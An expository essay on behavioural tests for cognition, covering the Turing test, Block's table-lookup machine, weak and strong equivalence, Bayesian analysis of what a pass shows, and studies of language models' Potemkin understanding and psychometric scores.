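# Behavioural tests for cognition and the processes that can pass them

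## What a passed test is meant to show

In a behavioural test for cognition, a tester gives a system some inputs and scores only its responses, without looking at how it produced them. The system may be a child, a crow or a computer program, and the capacity under test may be as narrow as multiplication or as broad as intelligence. School exams are behavioural tests, and so is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which.

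Behavioural tests measure only responses, which makes them easy to run and widely applicable, but identical responses can come from different processes. A student who understands a subject and one who has memorised last year's answers may hand in identical scripts, and the same can happen with animals and machines. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that a test should require only the right behaviour. Others would add a processing constraint, meaning a condition on how a system produces its behaviour. Others think that limits on memory and time already rule out the objectionable processes, and still others think that nobody can design a good test without first having an account of the process it is meant to detect.

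Testers usually care about test answers as evidence of something else. An examiner in medicine, for example, wants to know how the candidate will treat patients. Testers infer a capacity from a few observed responses, then use that capacity to predict conduct that nobody has observed yet.

The Sally-Anne task is a standard test from developmental psychology. Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. The tester asks where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "on the table" has kept Sally's belief apart from the facts. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe how researchers went from saying "passes the Sally-Anne task" to "can attribute false beliefs" to "has theory of mind" (the ability to reason about other minds), and came to use the three phrases interchangeably.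 Researchers then gave the task to language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and interpreted the scores the same way.

People make the second step informally all the time. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing a language model get something right or wrong and then guessing where else it would succeed. The guesses followed a consistent, predictable pattern but were a poor guide to the models. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because their strengths were not where people expected. The models are old now, but the finding is about how people infer ability, a habit they formed by judging other people.

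### Function and process

Two terms help distinguish what a tester observes from what remains hidden. A system's input-output function pairs every possible input, or history of inputs, with a response. Its process is the series of steps and internal states that lead from input to response.

Two machines can produce the same products by different processes. One uses a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with a ready-made response. Its table has 9,801 entries, one for every product from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99, and the machine finds the right entry when someone types in two numbers. The other machine does long multiplication, digit by digit. Within that range, the two have the same input-output function. Hu and colleagues use a similar example to separate two questions about a language model that multiplies, namely whether it gives the same products as people and whether it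 has learned the procedure people use to work them out. A lookup table would give the same products without using that procedure. They add that people may sometimes use lookup tables too. Most adults, for example, recall the answer to seven times eight instead of calculating it.

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard vocabulary for this in 1982, and the entry on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains it. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses and the steps it performs on them. The implementational level covers the neurons or circuits that carry out those steps. The table and the long multiplication agree at the first level and differ at the second, and an engineer could build either in silicon or brass. A description of what a system does therefore doesn't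 specify how it does it. To choose the option with the highest expected value, one system may calculate every value and compare them, while another samples a few possible outcomes and averages them.

Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent when they compute the same input-output function, as Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. Strong equivalence, in Zenon Pylyshyn's sense, also requires the same algorithm and the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues say that the Turing test tests only for weak equivalence.

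Passing a test does not establish even weak equivalence, which requires two systems to have the same input-output function across every question anyone might ask. A conversation samples only a tiny part of that function. A tester who hopes to learn about process must infer the function from the sample, and then the process from the function. Asking more questions strengthens the first inference, but no number of questions can distinguish two systems that have the same input-output function.

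### Two claims about passing

People who defend behavioural tests may be making either of two claims. One is that cognition is nothing more than behaving in the right way under suitably demanding conditions. The other is that passing a test is evidence of cognition, as a fever is evidence of infection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes two readings of what passing shows. On the first, passing is logically sufficient for intelligence, so nothing unintelligent could possibly pass. A single coherent counterexample refutes that, even if no one could ever build it. The philosopher Ned Block supplied the best-known candidate, an imaginary machine that answers everything from a vast stored list. On the second reading, passing is evidence of intelligence, which can be strong or weak and which later findings can overturn. The philosopher James Moor's example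 is a machine that passes and then turns out to have had a human operating it by remote control. We would then revise our opinion of that machine without having to conclude that the test was worthless.

A passed test would be weaker evidence of a capacity if there were a real chance that the system passed by some process that does not bring the rest of the capacity with it. The mere conceivability of Block's machine does not weaken the evidence, just as doctors don't stop trusting thermometers because a patient could, in principle, have held one against a radiator.

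An unintelligent machine might get through a single conversation by luck. The Stanford entry points out that over many long runs against different skilled judges, the chance of a lucky pass can be made as small as we like. Repeat runs do not rule out a process that passes reliably for the wrong reasons, because it will pass them too.

### What a pass is worth when two processes can earn it

A calculation with invented figures illustrates this. Suppose a system runs on one of two processes, A or B, and a tester wants to predict its success on a new task.

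| Process | Passes the first test | Passes the second test | Succeeds on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Before any test, the tester thinks A and B equally likely. After the system passes the first test, Bayes' rule gives the probability of A as (0.5 × 0.95) divided by (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95), which is still 0.5 because both processes pass equally often. The predicted chance of success on the new task is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.55, and ten more passes on tests like the first would not change that.

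If the tester knows that the population contains only A, the prediction is 0.9. The test is the same, so all the improvement comes from knowing the population.

With only processes A and B, passing the test does not change the predicted chance of success in either population. Real tests are useful because they screen out those who lack the capacity altogether. A third process, C, is that of a person who has not learned the subject, with a 0.05 chance of passing the test and a 0.1 chance of succeeding at the new task. Among people, half of them A and half C, a pass raises the predicted chance of success from 0.5 to 0.86, so the test is a good one. In a population with equal shares of A, B and C, the same pass raises it only from 0.4 to about 0.54. A test that is sound for people can therefore be unsound for a mixed population, and no amount of checking it on people will reveal this.

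The remedy in the example is the second test. If the system passes that too, the probability of A rises to 0.9 and the prediction to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. A failure would lower the prediction to 0.27. (Both figures assume that the test results are independent for a given process.) The second test is also purely behavioural, so the tester still doesn't need to look inside the system. But to choose that test, the tester needs some idea of what B is and where it fails.

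Something like process B may well be common among language models. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why exams work for people when they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. They answer that people misunderstand things in few and orderly ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake. They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone set. Any human who interprets all of them correctly will also interpret the concept correctly in every other case.

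A keystone set rules out only the misunderstandings that people have, so it is valid for language models if they can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people can. If models can also go wrong in other ways, a model can answer every question in the set correctly and still have the concept wrong. Its high score on a sample of exam questions would still be a fair predictor of its score on a similar sample, but would not justify concluding that it can use the concept correctly in other ways.

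To see whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged whether something was an example a little over a quarter of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. Current models may do far better, and the study assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, which may not be true. Even so, what an exam shows depends on the ways in which those who take it could realistically fail.

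Comparing test scores across cultures or languages requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that the items measure the same thing in both groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, applies this condition to personality questionnaires. A statistical model relates a person's underlying trait to their answers to each item. If its parameters differ significantly between human answers and a language model's, the scores can't be compared. In that case, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in humans and the language model, if the language model has a personality.

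Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested directly whether scores predict behaviour. They gave 17 language models three questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality, that psychologists had validated on people. They then had the models do ordinary tasks in which those attitudes might show, which were writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters, and advising on moral dilemmas. The scores did not match the models' behaviour on these tasks. For sexism and racism the correlation was even negative, so models with better scores tended to behave worse. Yet the scores related to one another much as theory and human data predict, with sexism going along with racism, for instance, so a researcher who checked only whether the tests agreed with each other would have missed the problem.

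These are questionnaires about attitudes, not tests of ability, and it is debatable whether what the sexism scale measures would show up in a reference letter. Still, this is a real case of a test with a good record in one population and none in another.

### Which differences matter

A class may be said to have inductive unity if its members are alike enough that we can expect what we learn about some of them to hold for the rest. Systems that run on process A form such a class as far as the new task goes, but systems that pass the first test do not.

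The idea is older than language models. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, used the example of jade, which is two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, and someone then learns from the records that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence about the colour of jadeite and none about nephrite, although each stone was an instance of green jade. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical version in which fifty thousand arthritis patients have improved on ibuprofen. Each of them is also a person with arthritis or lupus, but no doctor would prescribe ibuprofen for lupus on that evidence.

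The worry about behavioural tests is that "passes the test" may be like "jade", which names two different minerals. If every passer so far has been human, the records provide a lot of evidence about humans but may provide none about the first machine to pass.

Philosophers call a category a natural kind when it supports prediction and explanation because it matches real structure in the world. According to the entry on natural kinds in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, dogs and hurricanes are natural kinds, but "round and green things" is not, since Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls have nothing else in common. On a widely held account, the members of a kind share a loose cluster of properties held together by some causal mechanism, so anyone who observes a few of the properties can expect the others. The entry connects this with a rule of psychological testing, that a score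 is informative only if the trait has further properties the test does not measure. If "intelligence" means only whatever an IQ test measures, the test cannot fail to measure it, and a high score gives no further information about the person.

One could object that any class, including human beings, can be divided if someone looks hard enough for differences. Kim gives the example of emeralds, which can be divided into African and non-African. This division does no harm, because African emeralds are a reliable guide to the others. A difference between members therefore counts against a class only if it makes predictions from some members to others unreliable.

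This is why a difference in material need not matter. Block repeats Hilary Putnam's example of a rigid round peg, one inch across, that will not go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal in a rigid board. The geometry explains why, whether the peg is metal or glass. The entry on multiple realizability in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. García, Salcedo-Gómez and Vázquez-del-Mercado (2024) argue in *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds* that some cognitive capacities are natural kinds because of how they organise information processing. If that is right, two systems with the same organisation can belong to one kind even if their tissue differs or one of them has no tissue.

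What a system is made of matters when it affects what the system will do. Predicting when a peg will crumble, for example, requires knowing its material. There is also a dispute about how often the same capacity arises in nature in truly different ways. Experimenters once rerouted the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see. Sceptics replied that these ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had taken on some of the anatomy of visual cortex.

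The same standard applies to process. Someone who multiplies by repeated doubling and someone who uses long multiplication follow different algorithms, but both can multiply numbers they haven't seen before. Each person's answers are therefore a good guide to the other's, though not to the other's speed or the mistakes they make when tired. The machine with the stored table is a good guide only up to 99 × 99, and has no entry for 137 × 24. For most purposes, then, a tester needs more than agreement on a list of test items but doesn't need strong equivalence.

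Hu and colleagues give the simplest case of a pass that is no evidence of the ability being tested. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks a participant's forehead with a red dot and shows it a mirror. A child or animal that reaches for its own forehead rather than the reflection counts as recognising itself. In the example, an engineer who has heard of the test builds a robot whose only rule is to move its arm to its forehead if a red dot is in view. The robot passes, and the engineer claims that either it recognises its reflection or the test was never valid for people.

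Neither conclusion follows. The test may still be good for children because no child uses the robot's rule, just as the first test in the calculation was good so long as B was absent. The robot and the child respond alike to one input but differently to almost every other. The robot will touch its own forehead when it sees a red dot on somebody else's, and will do nothing when marked with a blue dot. Further behavioural tests are enough to show that the robot uses a different process, since it is not even weakly equivalent to a child. But the engineer can respond to each new test by adding another rule, and every rule brings the robot's input-output function a little closer to the child's.

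## The view that behaviour is enough

Suppose the engineer went on adding rules until no further test could tell the robot from a child. Someone who thinks behaviour is enough would say that the robot could then do whatever the tests were testing for, and that only engineers need to care how it did so. The philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Michael Dummett held similar views about what intelligence is, or what it is to know a language. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test on the more practical ground that nothing unintelligent could pass it. It is less clear whether Turing himself held either position.

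### Turing's proposal

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began by asking whether machines can think, a question he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

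Typing hides the players' looks and voices, and the interrogator may raise almost any subject. In Turing's specimen exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764, giving an answer that is 100 too low. Turing doesn't remark on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

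Turing limited the game to digital computers but set no conditions on how they arrived at their answers. He accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the game for that reason, so a failure proves little, but he gave more weight to a pass.

Turing's main argument for ignoring process was a reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, taken strictly, this means the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same goes for other people. With people, we instead follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners already use a version of the game, the oral exam, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In Turing's imaginary exam, a poet who has written of a summer's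 day has to say why a winter's day would not do. The poet says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the poet replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep giving answers like these.

He returned to the subject in a 1952 BBC radio discussion with Jefferson and others. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said that he did not want to define thinking and saw no need to agree on a definition. The judges could ask anything and the machine could use tricks. *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) reports that the mathematician Max Newman took the rules to mean that nobody may go "behind the scenes" to criticise the machine's method, and that Turing agreed.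 Turing also said that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we regard it not as thinking but as "unimaginative donkey-work".

That remark is a fair warning to anyone who wants to judge a machine by its inner workings. If people withdraw credit whenever they learn how something works, their doing so is weak evidence about the machine. But some methods may still deserve more credit than others.

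Proudfoot argues that Turing was not a behaviourist, because the game measures how the interrogator reacts, and a behaviourist would have had no reason to build it around deception or to include a human player. In 1948 Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the thing itself. On her reading, a machine is intelligent if it seems so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game, much as a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. The process that produces the machine's behaviour is irrelevant on this reading too.

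### Colds and fluency

Ryle made a philosophical case for the view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), a year before Turing's paper. He argued against the idea that what makes an action intelligent is a hidden mental act behind it, such as consulting a rule. People can also consult a rule well or badly. If doing it well required another hidden act, and that act required another, nobody could ever begin.

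Ryle did not think one good performance was enough. A drunk man at a chessboard may make the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators call it luck if most of his other moves break the rules, if he would be unlikely to repeat it in the same position, and if he can't say what threat he was under. They judge the move by what else he does and would do, not by a private event in his head.

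*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) illustrates the disagreement with two remarks. In the first, Victoria says that Peter isn't really sick and is faking it to get out of school. This makes sense, because a cold has a hidden cause, a germ, and coughing is only a sign of it. In the second, she says that Pietro, who has just talked with you for an hour in perfect Italian, isn't really fluent and is faking it to win a scholarship for Italians. This is silly, because "the symptoms are the fluency". People who accept the Turing test think that intelligence is like fluency, while those who reject it think that it is like a cold, though they disagree about what the hidden cause is.

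Pietro could cheat by having an Italian friend whisper to him through an earpiece. Victoria would then be right, but she would have discovered that Pietro can't speak Italian without the earpiece, which is a fact about what he can do. To refute the fluency view, she would need someone who would speak perfect Italian in every circumstance and still not be fluent. Block tries to provide a similar counterexample about intelligence with his machine that has a stored list.

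Dummett applied the same thought to knowledge of a language in *What Is a Theory of Meaning? (II)* (1976). He took a theory of meaning to set out what a speaker knows by analysing a skill, without any hypothesis about the mechanism behind it. So if a Martian learned a human language, or an engineer built a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we would have as much right to attribute that knowledge to them as to a human being, even if they worked quite differently inside.

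If we aren't describing a mechanism when we say that a person knows Italian, then a Martian's different mechanism is no reason to deny that it knows Italian. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky reject that premise because they take knowledge of a language to be a real structure in the speaker's mind, and they would want to know what the Martian had instead. Dummett's position also has an internal difficulty, which the philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai calls the delivery problem. If speakers have implicit knowledge of a theory, we must explain how that knowledge gives them the meaning of a sentence they have just heard. Tsai proposes dropping the assumption that mastering a language requires such knowledge. Anyone who keeps the assumption and uses the knowledge to explain what speakers do has begun to describe a process.

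### How much a conversation can probe

In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), Dennett defended the Turing test without relying on any view of what intelligence is. He compared it to a quick test for a great city. He suggested that a city is great if, on any randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain elaborate French fish dish for lunch. These things aren't what make a city great, but a city that offers all of them will almost certainly offer thousands of others. A small town could cheat by hiring musicians, athletes and a chef and borrowing a cheap Rembrandt, but Dennett saw no reason to worry about that because he thought no town would bother.

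Dennett thought that conversation works in the same way, because ordinary remarks draw on so much knowledge. He took one example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee refuses a group a parade permit either because "they advocated violence" or because "they feared violence". To know who "they" are, a listener needs to know something about committees, protesters and permits. Dennett concluded that nothing could win the unrestricted game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He wrote "I defy anyone to improve upon it" of the test as Turing conceived it, in a line that Shieber quotes.

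The test must be unrestricted. The small town can cheat because it knows the list in advance, but a machine's builder can't prepare for specific questions when the judge can ask anything and follow up on any answer. Mancoridis and colleagues found that language models could define concepts they then failed to apply, but this is limited evidence against Dennett, because a judge who had just heard a good definition of a haiku could expose the failure by asking for one.

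*Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) went further, arguing that a judge can probe the network of associations that people build up over a lifetime, and can even detect physical differences between the players. In 1990 French had suggested asking how good a name "Flugly" would be for a teddy bear or for a glamorous film star. People agree about such things without being able to say why. He inferred that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as we have. If he is right, the judge can learn a great deal about what is inside the machine from the conversation alone. But his argument assumes that only a human life could supply the associations, and a language model may pick up many of them from what people have written.

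### Passing as evidence

The philosopher James Moor, whose remote-controlled machine appeared in the previous section, treated a pass as inductive evidence that a machine thinks, rather than a guarantee of intelligence, in *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976). Saygin, Cicekli and Akman give his two reasons for considering a pass good evidence in *Turing Test*, a survey of fifty years of debate. The format lets a judge test, directly or indirectly, almost any activity that would count as evidence of thinking. It also encourages severe testing, since skill at one task is not enough to pass.

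In reply to people who want to know about a machine's inner workings, Moor accepted that such information might overturn a conclusion that the machine thinks. But he thought nobody had shown that we need the information before we can draw the conclusion. We reach conclusions about other people without examining their brains.

Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a machine's success was better explained by its physical structure, its program and its surroundings, with no mention of thought. Moor replied, as Saygin and colleagues recount, that explanations at different levels need not compete. One could explain the same success through millions of changes in circuit states or through a theory of mind, and the second would be easier to understand. This reply works against Stalker, because an account of circuits is compatible with an account of thinking, but it doesn't work against every alternative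 explanation. If a candidate passed an exam by memorising the answers, memorisation competes with understanding as an explanation of the pass, because it isn't a lower-level description of understanding the subject.

Process also mattered to Moor, who treated behaviour as evidence of what goes on inside. In a passage that Proudfoot quotes, he says his reason for believing that other people think is that his theory of their actions includes "a number of inner information processes".

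Palminteri and Wu, in *Beyond Computational Functionalism* (2025), extend this approach to consciousness in machines. Many researchers list processes that scientific theories associate with consciousness and check whether an AI system has them. Palminteri and Wu accept that a match could be sufficient for calling a system conscious, but deny that it is necessary. They argue that in science, researchers postulate consciousness to explain behaviour, and that it is a double standard to demand a check of machines' computations when nobody checked other people's before considering them conscious.

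They state the inference in Bayesian form. Let Z be the hidden property and X the behaviour:

P(Z | X) ∝ P(X | Z) × P(Z)

The probability of Z given X is proportional to the probability that a system with Z would produce X, multiplied by the prior probability of Z. The same rule applies to people and machines, but we may start with a lower P(Z) for things unlike ourselves and so require more evidence. No single test is final. Someone who accepts the rule can still doubt that a particular system has Z, and Palminteri and Wu themselves thought that the language models of the time were probably not conscious in the richer sense of the word.

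However, a low starting probability is only one way machines may differ from people. The behaviour is also weaker evidence if systems without Z often produce it, as process B did in the earlier calculation. Language models might produce it without having Z because they were trained on what conscious people have written. A tester can therefore apply the same rule to people and machines and still give the same behaviour less weight in a machine.

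Palminteri and Wu also have a broad idea of behaviour. They discuss Hilary Putnam's imaginary Super-Super-Spartans, who feel pain but have learned to suppress every sign of it. A visiting scientist wrongly concludes that they feel no pain, but Palminteri and Wu think she reasoned correctly from the evidence she had. They add that she would change her mind if she came back with equipment for recording neural activity. Neural activity is internal, so they are defending inference from anything observable, which includes more than a behavioural test would score.

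### A rule against behavioural evidence

People readily attribute minds to things. In the 1960s, for example, some grew attached to ELIZA, a simple program that played a therapist. Partly for this reason, critics of AI testing often argue that good performance should count as evidence of cognition only if there is some theoretical reason to take it seriously. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this rule in the work of Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, among others. They argue that fluent text is not evidence of understanding in a system without symbol grounding, meaning a connection between its words and things in the world.

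A tester can't consistently treat failures as evidence against a system while treating passes as no evidence at all. The probability that the system has the capacity, as judged before the test, must equal the average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is, so if a failure would lower it, a pass must raise it. Rushing therefore gives the critics a more careful rule. Let H be the claim that a system has the capacity, E that it passes the test, and F that it has the theoretical feature.

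1. P(H | E) = P(H). On its own, a pass makes no difference.
2. P(H | E, F) > P(H | F). If the system is known to have the feature, a pass counts in its favour.
3. P(H | not E, not F) < P(H | not F). If it is known to lack the feature, a failure counts against it.
4. P(H | E, F) > P(H | E). Given a pass, finding the feature makes the capacity more likely.

These conditions imply that P(F | not E) > P(F | E), so systems that fail are more likely to have the feature than systems that pass. By condition 1, the capacity is equally common among systems that pass and systems that fail. But by conditions 2 and 3, it is more common among those that pass, both in the group with the feature and in the group without it. Since the capacity is more common in the group with the feature (condition 4), the overall rates can be equal only if a smaller share of the systems that pass than of those that fail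 have the feature.

Some invented figures for the probability of the capacity show how this happens.

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lacks the feature | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If 20% of the systems that pass have the feature, the overall figure for passing systems is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42. For failing systems to also reach 0.42, 64% of them must have the feature. As Rushing points out, a rubbish bin that fails to answer our questions would become more likely to have symbol grounding, and a student who answers them would become less likely to have it. But the critics believe grounding helps produce good answers, so they should treat good answers as evidence of grounding.

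The rule still fails if the feature is strictly necessary for the capacity. Both figures in the bottom row then become zero and condition 3 no longer holds, but the absurd result still follows from the top row.

Rushing also considers a weaker rule, under which a pass counts for very little instead of nothing. He argues that this usually leads to the same absurdity, unless failures are so rare that the impressive behaviour is commonplace. This argument is less secure, because someone might think that the feature is necessary for the capacity and also very rare. A pass could then make both the feature and the capacity slightly more likely, and nothing absurd would follow.

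The derivation refutes a blanket refusal to learn from behaviour until someone has found the right feature. It does not refute the claim that a capacity requires a certain process. A person can hold that nothing understands Italian without symbol grounding and still treat good Italian as evidence of both understanding and grounding. Nor does it refute a tester who discounts a particular test because a known rival process passes it just as often. In the earlier calculation with processes A and B, a pass provided no evidence. Once the tester knew the process, a pass added no information, so condition 2 did not hold and no absurdity followed.

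Someone who already knows that a system lacks a necessary feature can also ignore the tests it passes. Bender and Koller take a similar position on language models. But anyone who does this must also ignore the tests the system fails, which critics of AI often cite.

Rushing advises asking how each plausible theory explains the behaviour, and weighing the behaviour as evidence accordingly. If a system does something that a favoured theory ruled out, we should have less confidence in that theory. This approach requires some idea of the processes that could produce the behaviour, but it doesn't require examining the system's internal workings.

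### Why a pass should predict anything

After hearing Pietro speak Italian for an hour, you would expect him to be able to order lunch in Rome. You would expect this because you know how people learn languages. Nobody learns enough Italian for an hour of unscripted conversation without learning a great deal more. The fluency example is persuasive partly because Pietro is human, and it would be less persuasive if the speaker were a new kind of machine.

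On Ryle's account, being clever is a matter of what someone would do across a wide range of situations, so calling them clever does predict how they will behave in situations nobody has seen. But the account gives no reason why the behaviour we have seen should be a guide to the rest. Two systems might behave the same way throughout a test and differently the next day. Proudfoot's reading of Turing has the same problem, since machines that make the same impression on an average judge may have little else in common.

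The reason Dennett and French give is that the test is so demanding that only the right sort of system could pass. For French, that means a system that has lived something like a human life. Dennett's argument requires only that any process good enough to pass will also be good at much else, however it works. Systems that pass could then work differently inside and still form a class with inductive unity, at least for the abilities that conversation draws on. But this is a claim about which processes can exist and how much else each can do. A transcript of a successful conversation can't establish it, because a system of the wrong kind that passed would have produced the same transcript.

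## The view that some ways of producing behaviour must be ruled out

Block's counterexample to views like Ryle's and Dummett's comes from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He used "psychologism" for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. If psychologism is true, two systems could have the same input-output function even though one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all. Block used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than other people.

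Ned Block first improved the behavioural definition of intelligence until the usual objections no longer worked against it. He then described a machine that meets the improved definition but has, in his view, "the intelligence of a toaster".

### From a pass to a capacity

The crudest behavioural definition of intelligence is passing the Turing test. By this definition, the test cannot be wrong, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed had only blown a fuse. Block therefore revised the definition to require a disposition to pass, which depends on what the system would reliably do. A single result can then be misleading, because a system may pass or fail by chance.

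This definition still depends on a judge. A sharp judge might fail an intelligent machine because its style reveals that it is a machine, and a gullible one might pass a mindless program, as some people did with ELIZA. Asking the judge whether the machine seems intelligent, instead of whether it is human, makes the definition circular. Block removed the judge by granting his opponents, despite his doubts, that a "sensible" reply could be defined without relying on the idea of intelligence. Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, then becomes the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The definition now covers a system's whole input-output function for conversation, including its replies to questions nobody thinks to ask.

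Philosophers had three standard objections to behaviourism, the view that mental states are just behaviour and dispositions to behave. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued that what a desire makes people do depends on their other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the one you offer only if she doesn't suspect that it is axle grease and doesn't mind owing you a favour. The second objection used perfect actors, such as Putnam's Super-Super-Spartans, who hide every sign of their pain, and their opposites, who feel no pain and fake it flawlessly. The third was that paralysed people can be in pain without being able to show it.

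Block thought these objections decisive for pain, but he noticed that for intelligence they show only that the disposition to reply sensibly isn't necessary. An intelligent machine might act stupid because it believes that this is in its interest. The disposition could still be sufficient for intelligence, because although people who feel no pain can pretend to be in pain, it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

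Block then fixed the remaining weakness in the behaviourist's position by changing "disposition" to "capacity". A disposition is roughly a set of statements of the form "if input *i* occurs, the system gives output *o*". A capacity adds an internal condition: "if the system is in state *s* and *i* occurs, it gives *o*". The state might be wanting to answer, having working muscles or, in a machine, having intact fuses. A paralysed person and someone feigning stupidity both have the capacity to reply sensibly, even though neither is using it. A strict behaviourist might object to mentioning internal states, but Block was happy to concede too much because he thought even this version was false.

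### The machine that searches conversations

The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagined a large and clever team going through all of them and keeping those that read as conversations in which at least one party talks sense. To make the replies convincing, the team could choose those that a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would give. The team then records the conversations on tape and gives the tape to a simple machine.

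The computer scientist Drew McDermott illustrates table lookup with an exchange in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). The judge types "It's so sunny today". The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, "Gee, the forecast was for rain." The judge replies, "Yes, I lied." The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" The machine has only matched letters, and a member of the team thought of the joke, perhaps years earlier, but the judge may think that the machine noticed the trick and made a joke about it.

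In Block's other version, the team stores the conversations as a tree. Each possible opening remark is a branch, and the team writes one reply to it. That reply then branches into everything the judge might say next, again with one reply each. If the judge had begun with "Looks like rain", the machine would have followed a different branch and typed "My garden can use it!" The tree saves space because conversations that begin the same way share a branch. Since there is only one reply at each point, a machine could find the next one from the judge's remarks alone.

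McDermott adds that the team must store a time with each reply, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. He also says the judges must not compare notes, or they might find that the same remarks always get the same answers.

Block compared the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that someone else has thought of. The person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question before answering it, but the team never hears the judge, and everyone on it could be dead before the conversation starts. Block concluded that the machine itself has the capacity to answer, as the definition requires, although all the intelligence in its answers comes from the team.

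The same method would work for bodily movement as well as typing. Block imagined a being whose eyes deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. There are finitely many such pictures, and finitely many sequences of them in any given time, so a team could in principle list a movement for each sequence. This would complete the work of the engineer who kept adding rules to the mirror-test robot. The robot would then act as a person would in every situation by looking up its movements in the list.

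### Why nobody has to build it

Block used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller, because only the judge's half can vary freely, but on the same figures it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

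Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also considered the suggestion that the definition might be a law of psychology. The machine would then have to be compatible with the laws of psychology, but it would not have to obey the laws of physics, which determine how much information fits on a tape. If matter were infinitely divisible, the whole list might fit inside a head, and people in such a world could think exactly as we do. The supposed law would therefore be false in a world with our psychology.

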